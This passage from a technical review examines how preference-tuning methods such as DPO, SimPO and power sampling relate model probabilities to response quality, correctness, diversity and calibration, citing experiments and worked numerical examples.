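where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. To flip the order, training has to add $c$ nats to the preferred response's relative log-probability, and at that point $m$ equals $\beta c$.

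Every pair starts with $m = 0$ and a loss of 0.69, whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly. Each pair's weight in the next update is $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. The figures below use a beta of 0.1.

| Reference model's error | Loss needed to correct the order | Weight left at that point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.47 | 76% |
| 20 nats | 0.13 | 24% |
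| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1% |

DPO therefore cannot concentrate on the wrongly ordered pairs. At the start of training, it gives a pair that is wrong by 50 nats the same weight as one that is right by 50 nats, and the wrong pair's weight falls almost to zero before its order flips.

A loss of 0.13 also means that the implicit rewards predict the label with 88% confidence. If only 80% of people prefer the better response, a perfectly trained model's confidence stays below that level, which is why the 20-nat error in the earlier example remained at this beta. For clearer preferences, minimizing the objective requires correcting the error, but the researchers had to stop training long before the model reached that point.

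A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) has zero loss when the preferred response has gained a fixed number of nats on the other response, relative to the reference model. If that number is 10 and the reference model put the preferred response 20 nats behind, Chen and colleagues' result implies that perfect training will still leave it 10 nats behind.

Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that in the easy pairs one response was generally clearly better than the other. They recommend better reference models and training on fresh responses from the model itself. Their training experiments used a single dataset, but the threshold holds mathematically for DPO on any data.

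### Ranking accuracy and win rate move apart

Developers would have a good reason to remove this obstacle if models that ranked responses better also wrote better ones. Chen and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia 2.8B. At intervals during DPO training, they measured the model's ranking accuracy and its win rate against the reference model, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of the model's own responses.

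Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

They then changed the DPO loss by multiplying the reference model's term by a number between 0 and 2. Ordinary DPO uses 1, and at 0 the loss compares the tuned model's raw probabilities. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when this number was at least 1.25, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, higher ranking accuracy again came with a lower win rate.

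Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the two responses in each pair further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model had before preference training. This is a guess, and the evidence comes from one small model whose outputs were judged by another model. But it fits their warning that "We do not advocate for ranking accuracy as a metric of model quality".

### Preferred responses can lose probability

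The DPO loss depends on the model's probabilities only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain what the preferred one loses.

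They studied the simplest case they could construct, with one prompt and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained the model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO. The table gives the largest fall in that answer's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred answer | Among the tokens that gained |
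|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the last row, "No" was already well ahead of "Never" before DPO, and training increased its relative lead, as DPO is meant to do. The model ranks the training pair correctly, but it now often gives the opposite answer, "Yes".

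This happens because of how a model scores tokens. At each step it produces a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and multiplies it by each token's own vector to get that token's score. As an invented example, suppose these vectors had just two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−3, 2). DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, 2). The negativity the two words share cancels out, leaving only mildness. Adding (0, 2) to the hidden vector raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4, and lowers that of "Never" by 2, so "Yes" gains on both.

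For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and the other response, the measure is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Higher values mean that the model represents the two responses more similarly. This measure identified the pairs in real preference datasets that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

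The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied with the requests. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this and worked better than the usual remedy, an extra loss term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response.

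Displacement also appears in newer models. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to answer questions about images. DPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less probable. The researchers attribute this partly to words the responses share. If both responses correctly mention a dog, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of "dog" in the preferred one. Their method sets a target lead for each pair, in proportion to its length, and weakens the push against the rejected response once the preferred one reaches that lead. This kept the implicit reward of preferred responses from falling and generally improved results on tests of image understanding.

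### Making likelihood the reward

A more direct way to obtain the ranking is to drop the reference model from the loss, as RRHF and SLiC-HF did in 2023. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued for this on the grounds that DPO trains the model's probabilities relative to a reference model, while users get text generated from the model's probabilities alone. In their experiments, when DPO's implicit reward favoured the better response in a training pair, the model still gave that response a lower average log-probability per token than the worse one almost half the time.

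Their method uses that average as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss also requires the preferred response to lead by a margin, $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \gamma\big)$$

With typical settings of $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must be 0.5 nats higher than the rejected response's before the loss drops below 0.69. This threshold no longer depends on the size of the reference model's error.

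Meng and colleagues tested the method against others on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The figures below are win rates adjusted for answer length. "Base" models had learned only from public example answers before preference training, while "instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions. CPO is another method that ranks by the model's probabilities.

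| Method | What it compares | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | Change from the reference model | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | Log-probability per token | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| RRHF | Log-probability per token | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
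| CPO | Total log-probability | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |

SimPO is the best evidence that ranking by likelihood can help. A version trained from Gemma 2 9B, using labels from a stronger reward model, also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The other three methods in the table also rank by the model's own probabilities, but all did worse than DPO in all four settings. They differ from SimPO in other ways, such as including a term that rewards imitating the preferred response.

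Removing parts of SimPO gives a cleaner comparison. Without length normalization, SimPO compares total log-probabilities, which is the plainest form of the ranking ideal. The win rate then fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral instruct, well below DPO in both cases, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. When the preferred response is longer, its total log-probability is usually lower, so training can only reverse the order by making long strings much more probable in general.

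SimPO's success therefore supports ranking by average log-probability, which doesn't determine how often a model produces a response. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a 2025 paper, credits SimPO with matching the reward's order to the order of likelihoods at generation time. That is true of the per-token average, which some forms of beam search use to choose among candidates, but not of the probabilities used in ordinary sampling.

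Ranking accuracy and response quality also diverged in the margin experiments. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability, so its reward accuracy is the same as length-normalized ranking accuracy. As Meng and colleagues increased the margin, this accuracy rose on held-out pairs. The win rate rose at first and then fell, as it had in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO and a version of the SLiC-HF loss, with six settings for each. Every 50 steps they recorded the average log-probability of the better and worse responses in held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 new prompts, and used a reward model to estimate how often the answers would beat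 those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems.

Raising the probability of the better responses increased estimated wins only up to a point, and a curve with a peak fitted this relationship about 25% more closely than a straight line did. Wider gaps in probability between better and worse responses didn't reliably help either. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. The best models often did not combine a high probability for the better responses with a low probability for the worse ones.

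Shi and colleagues measured the average gap between responses, which differs from ranking accuracy because widening the gap in a pair already in the right order doesn't improve the ranking. Their results count against the idea that a stronger separation is always better, but they don't show that correcting a wrong order does harm. The estimated wins also come from a reward model, so they can leave out whatever that model doesn't measure.

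They did find that higher probabilities helped with recalling facts in question answering. Slightly lower probabilities went with more varied output and better answers to new prompts. To detect when probabilities have fallen too far, they suggest watching the ten most probable next tokens. Answers are likely to get worse if the total probability of those ten falls, or becomes concentrated on fewer of them while the better responses are losing probability.

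### Matching the distribution of approved responses

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, train the model towards a different target, the distribution of preferred responses, which they call the true human preference. They use individual responses labeled as preferred or not. They prove, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that the trained model approaches this distribution as the data grow. They tested the method on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

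This target doesn't rank responses by preference either. It comes from treating the reference model as a mixture of preferred and non-preferred responses, so a response's probability among the preferred ones is proportional to its reference probability times the chance that people approve of it. In the nosebleed example, suppose people approve of A ("Tilt your head back") 10% of the time, B (the short correct advice) 90%, C (the correct advice inside friendly paragraphs) 70%, and D ("It will stop by itself") 40%. The reference probabilities of A, B, C and D were 50%, 30%, 5% and 15%.

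| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 10% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Target probability | 12% | 65% | 8% | 14% |

The target ranks C last because the reference model rarely writes it, even though people approve of C far more often than A or D. Takahashi and colleagues' guarantee is about reproducing what approved text looks like, and rare good answers remain rare in such text.

### Ranking by the change in probability

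If a tuned model's raw probabilities are a poor guide to preference, the theory suggests dividing them by the reference model's. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored DPO models by implicit reward, which is based on this ratio, and compared them with reward models trained as separate classifiers. The benchmark pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and many pairs differ in a way that can be checked, such as a bug in a program.

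Using the tuned model's probabilities alone, without the reference model, clearly lowered accuracy. This agrees with the theory that information about preference lies in how tuning changes the probabilities. Including the reference model may also help by cancelling the effect of length, since a long response has a low probability under both models. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's ratio corrects for length indirectly in this way.

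But the division recovers preferences only on some kinds of pairs. The implicit reward of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model from Chen and colleagues' study favored the better response in 97.5% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. On older collections of preferences, including the Anthropic and Reddit data, its accuracy averaged 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Good classifiers scored between 71% and 75% on those collections. Lambert and colleagues point out that disagreement among raters limits accuracy on some of these sets to between 60% and 70%, and that some classifiers had trained on similar data. Starling 34B, a strong classifier that had not trained on similar data, still reached 71.4%.

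Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why implicit reward models lag behind explicit ones. They trained pairs of reward models, one of each type, from the same starting model with the same data and loss. The implicit model computed its reward from probabilities, while the explicit model used a small added layer to compute a score from the hidden vector at the end of the response. The averages below cover six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, all trained on general chat.

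| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

A simpler experiment showed the weakness more clearly. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit reward model still preferred agreement every time, but the implicit one did so only about 2% of the time.

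An explicit reward depends on the hidden vector, which tends to be similar for texts with the same meaning, while an implicit reward depends on the exact tokens, which compete for probability. When training raises the probability of one way of agreeing, it can lower the probability of another phrase that could have appeared in the same place. This competition among wordings makes raw probability a poor score, and it also affects what a model learns from preference pairs.

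Removing the reference model didn't close the gap between the two kinds of reward, so training the raw probabilities to rank by preference, in line with the ideal, has the same difficulty with wording.

In the last row of the table, however, the implicit reward did better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and disregard style, also found that DPO models did better than classifiers. Even a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored only 69.5% on this benchmark. Which kind of reward ranks better seems to depend on how the test pairs differ from the training pairs.

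### Other people's text and a model's own

Nearly all these tests, including those on AlpacaFarm, Anthropic and Reddit data, use fixed pairs of responses that other models or people wrote. A tuned model may be so unlikely to write either response in a pair that how it ranks them has no effect on what users see. A poor score can mean that the model has bad judgement, or just that its style is closer to that of the worse responses.

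A model can also judge pairs well without being able to write good answers. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Computer scientists believe that finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The model's implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model couldn't write any correct routes.

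They also proved that this is possible in general. To separate right answers from wrong ones by a reward margin of $\delta$, a model need not raise the probability of right answers above the reference model's by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\delta = \beta$, this factor is about 2.7. If the reference model found a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model could judge routes perfectly and still find one less than three times in a trillion.

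Win rate avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, since judges see only what the model writes. But it compares one model with another, so it doesn't show whether a single model's more probable responses are better than its less probable ones. Training on a model's own responses brings the two tests closer together. For their instruct models, Meng and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt and trained on the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They report higher win rates in this setting, which they attribute partly to better starting models.

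Recent work suggests that only part of the information needed to rank pairs may be easy to read from a model's internal states. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden vectors of models that pass their input through the same layers several times. The best classifiers picked the preferred reply in about 61% of 8,000 held-out pairs. An earlier version of the test, which counted ties as errors, gave an accuracy of 55.5% for the base model and at most 57.0% for two versions with further training. A more complex classifier might score higher, so these figures are not an upper limit on the information the models contain.

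None of the 2026 studies described here repeats Chen and colleagues' measurement of raw ranking accuracy, so the low scores Chen and colleagues found are established only for small models from 2024 and earlier. The threshold for DPO applies at any scale, but a stronger reference model may start with fewer or smaller errors. A more informative test would sample several responses from a current tuned model, have people rank them, and compare that ranking with the model's probabilities. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 came close, but it used the reference model's probabilities instead of the tuned model's, and a reward model's scores instead of people's rankings.

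## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, researchers can run much of that test without human raters. They sample several responses to a problem, check each one with a program, and compare the results with the model's probabilities. These tasks give the best evidence that more probable responses are better.

### Sharpening

A model can quickly calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that models therefore hold knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. They use *sharpening* to mean any process that moves probability towards the responses a model is already most certain about.

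In the simplest version, a program samples 50 responses at temperature 1 and keeps the most probable one. Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For every combination of model and task, the chosen response was right more often than a random sample. The results were mixed compared with greedy search, though every model improved on at least one task. The method failed when the model was already bad at the task. It also did badly when the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

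Training can make the gain permanent. Huang and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most probable responses and compared its accuracy with that of the original model under greedy search. The relative improvement was 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on a logic test and 2% on school mathematics.

Sharpening also fits the RLHF formula. If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, the best model is

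$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With a beta of 1/3, each response's probability becomes proportional to the fourth power of its original value. This exaggerates the differences between responses but never changes their order, so sharpening can help only if the model already tends to rank right answers near the top.

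### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from this kind of target directly, without any training. The *power distribution* raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Lowering the temperature looks similar but works on one token at a time. Suppose a model writes two-digit answers one digit at a time and considers only three answers.

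| Answer | Original probability | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| 30 | 30% | 26% | 35% |
| 35 | 30% | 26% | 35% |

The first digit is 3 with probability 0.6, because two answers start with it. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 0.69, which the two answers split equally, giving each about 0.35. The remaining answer falls from 0.4 to 0.31, so it goes from most probable to least probable. Karan and Du argue that this effect matters for reasoning, where a few tokens can largely decide whether a response is correct.

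There are too many possible strings to add up the powers for all of them, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program generates part of a response, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and chooses which version to keep by comparing their probabilities. Repeating these steps generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The GRPO training here used competition mathematics.

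| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

An untrained model thus came close to a trained one just by favouring its own more probable responses. However, low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Karan and Du's largest lead over GRPO, about 60 points in programming, is less impressive because it was on a Phi model whose score GRPO had lowered from 21% to 13%.

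Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained models towards the power distribution, which raised the accuracy of a single response by up to 23.0 points on MATH500. One ordinary sample from a trained model did slightly better than the published results for power sampling with 64 candidates.

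### Between questions and within a question

The ranking ideal is about responses to the same prompt, but some of the evidence for sharpening pools responses to different prompts. A model may give high probabilities to its answers on easy questions and low probabilities to its answers on hard ones. Correct responses will then have higher probabilities on average, even if the probabilities are useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

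*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) measured how probability relates to correctness, both across questions and among responses to the same question, on six benchmarks with Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across questions, more probable responses were usually more often correct, especially on MATH500. But among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, for both base and tuned models. MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. The correlation tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right.

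This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose method also chooses among responses to one question. The difference may come from the temperature, since Huang and colleagues sampled at 1, while Zenn and Geiping sampled these responses at 0.25, which removes most of the improbable mistakes. Probability could separate careless responses from decent ones well but still rank the decent ones poorly.

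Sharpening also does less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline was stronger than Karan and Du's. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME contest, accuracy was 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling, 16.7% with greedy search and 23.1% with reinforcement learning. Across their AIME tests, power sampling raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

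In another experiment, they let the base model write the response but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. When they kept the same opening word but used the base model's top token at those points, accuracy was 14.7%. So in this case reinforcement learning had changed the order of some tokens, which exaggerating the differences between the base model's probabilities would not have done. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that sampling from the power distribution more accurately helps only when the model already suits the task.

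### Confidence as a reward

Sharpening makes a model's confident errors more likely. In the nosebleed example, the base model assigns a probability of 50% to the harmful advice to tilt the head back and 30% to the short correct advice. Sharpening with an α of 4 raises the first to 88% and lowers the second to 11%.

A rise in average accuracy can hide losses on some questions. Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives the right one a probability of 60% on two thirds of the questions and 40% on the rest. With an α of 4, these probabilities become 84% and 16%. Average accuracy rises from 53% to 61%, while the model gets much worse on a third of the questions.

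Some developers reward a model for its own confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, because this requires no answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that every such method it examines works about as well at first as training on the true answers, but that accuracy later falls while the confidence reward keeps rising. On a given problem, training mostly strengthens whichever answer the model was already most likely to give, although it can still lead to corrections on other problems.

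### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often give a model several attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, known as *pass@k*, is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose model A solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while model B always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, A solves 30% of the problems on average and B solves 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A solves an average of 97% at least once, while B still solves 50%.

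In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that real models behave somewhat like this. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study's results show that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on their 120 AIME problems, using Qwen3 models of two sizes.

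| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The differences in the last row are small, and some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even so, an advantage of more than eight points on the first attempt had disappeared.

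The loss may be avoidable. The mixture of the two 4B models, with 4% of its tokens borrowed, solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts and did nearly as well as the trained model on one attempt. Karan and Du report that power sampling on MATH500 beat GRPO at every number of attempts above one and matched the base model as the number of attempts grew. But Zhang and colleagues found a slight loss on the same benchmark, where power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems within eight attempts and ordinary sampling solved 408.

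### Collapse onto one solution

A model can also lose variety among its correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with many right answers, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety.

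They trained Qwen2.5-3B in five domains with three reinforcement learning methods, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method. Leading commercial models' answers also varied very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 networks correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each network produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

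Equal rewards don't require this, since the ideal solution under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds between two correct answers. The learning process can still change the odds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how they move in a simplified model without a penalty:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a$ is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the other half. Both correct answers have an $a$ of 0.5, so the log odds of the first over the second grow at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The model produces the first answer more often, so training reinforces it more often. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because $a$ for the correct answers shrinks towards zero.

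Random noise in training also lowers entropy. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 50% each, and a noisy update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probabilities stay the same, but either result has an entropy of 0.971 bits instead of 1. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that under certain conditions such losses accumulate over repeated updates. Their theory predicts that average entropy falls even when training penalizes every sample equally, and they report experiments that support this.

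Several remedies give rare correct solutions more weight:

- The method that divides an answer's reward by its probability, described earlier, estimates that probability from how often the answer appears in a batch of samples. A correct answer that appears once in 16 samples therefore earns eight times as much as one that appears eight times.
- d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution that the model finds and train on all of them equally often. This improved both accuracy and variety at three model sizes.
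- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a loss that makes the model's length-normalized probabilities follow the rewards within each group of samples. On hard optimization puzzles, a measure of how close solutions came to the best known ones rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%.

Li and colleagues' loss applies the ranking ideal to correctness or solution quality instead of preference. Unlike ordinary training, it also treats equally good answers equally.

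Losing variety may eventually harm accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training in two model families, after the models had lost distinct ways of solving problems. In their tests, a method that prompts for different strategies and balances progress across them prevented the drop.

### Many lines of reasoning to one answer

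Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, or *trace*, before they answer. The probability that a model will reach an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every trace that ends in it, just as the probability of a meaning is a sum over its wordings. The most probable trace can therefore end in an answer that isn't the most probable one. Suppose three traces lead to the right answer, 12, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15. One trace leads to 15 with probability 0.30, and the remaining 0.17 is spread thinly over traces to other answers. The model reaches 12 in 53% of its attempts, but its most probable trace ends in 15. Sharpening with an α of 4 raises the probability of 15 to 72% and lowers that of 12 to 28%.

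A program estimates these sums by drawing several traces and taking the most common final answer, a method called *self-consistency* or majority voting. Huang and colleagues point out that this amounts to ranking by the summed probability. In their tests, it generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most probable response did.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight traces per problem from three models and compared an equal vote with one weighted using trace probabilities to imitate the power distribution with an α of 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine settings. The table shows the mathematics results.

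| Model | One random trace | Equal vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% |

Each trace is weighted by the cube of its probability, so a trace that is 5 nats more probable than another counts about three million times as much. The weighted vote therefore usually adopts the answer of the most probable trace. This did somewhat better than choosing a random trace for two of the models and clearly worse for Nemotron, which fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that the relationship between probability and correctness within a question is weak and inconsistent.

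In one of the settings, weighting raised the average share of probability on correct traces from 43% to 46%. But it raised the share on the most popular wrong answer even more, so on average the right answer went from 13 points ahead to 7 points behind.

### From correctness to preference

Correctness can stand in for preference when people want a right answer and don't mind which one they get, as when someone needs the sum of two numbers. Even in this favourable case, the total probability of an answer tracks quality best, and the probability of one exact string is a much weaker guide.

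Correctness can't rank answers that are all correct. For example, two programs may pass the same tests even though one is much easier to read, and the nosebleed responses B and C contain the same sound advice. Correctness can also conflict with preference, as it does for the quarter of people who would choose the harmful response A.

Karan and Du included one test of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2. Power sampling raised the win rate from 1.6% to 2.9% for one model, from 7.1% to 8.6% for another and from 14.8% to 17.7% for the third. Low temperature did slightly better on the third model, at 18.2%. So more probable responses can also be a little more helpful, at least when a model is the judge.

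Majority voting is also harder to apply to preferences. It can count how many solutions to an equation end in the same number, but letters of condolence have no final answer to compare. A program could group letters by similarity and choose one from the largest group, but that would be the kind of letter the model writes most often, which may not be the kind a grieving person would want.

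## Measurements of tuned models as predictors

People also use a language model's probabilities without sampling from them. Together the probabilities form a *predictive distribution*, an estimate of how likely each possible continuation is. Such an estimate has several uses:

- A student who sees that a model gives one exam answer 95% and another 40% knows which to check.
- A hospital can have a doctor review every answer below some level of confidence, where most of the errors should be.
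- A forecaster can read off how likely a model thinks an event or a person's next choice is.
- A pollster can sample many answers to a survey question, hoping that they vary as people's answers would.
- An editor can find out whether a phrase is a cliché by looking up its probability.

When a model is used as a predictor, the probability it gives an outcome should match how often that outcome happens, whether or not people like it. Putting the probabilities in the right order usually isn't enough. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its first choice 99%, that choice may still be the best guess, but the 99% would mislead anyone deciding whether to check it.

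### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. In this invented example, a model has answered 100 questions.

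| Answers in the group | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 30 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 9 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that always assigns 25% to each of four options, which is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. ECE also depends on how researchers group the predictions, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes.

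To detect errors, a model's confidence must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If training moved every confidence in the table halfway to 100%, the ECE would rise from 9 to 19 points, but the answers would stay in the same order. The hospital could still find the riskiest answers if it chose a new cut-off. A model that becomes less calibrated therefore doesn't necessarily become worse at flagging its own errors.

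### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that tuning can worsen calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.7 percentage points before tuning to 7.4 afterwards.

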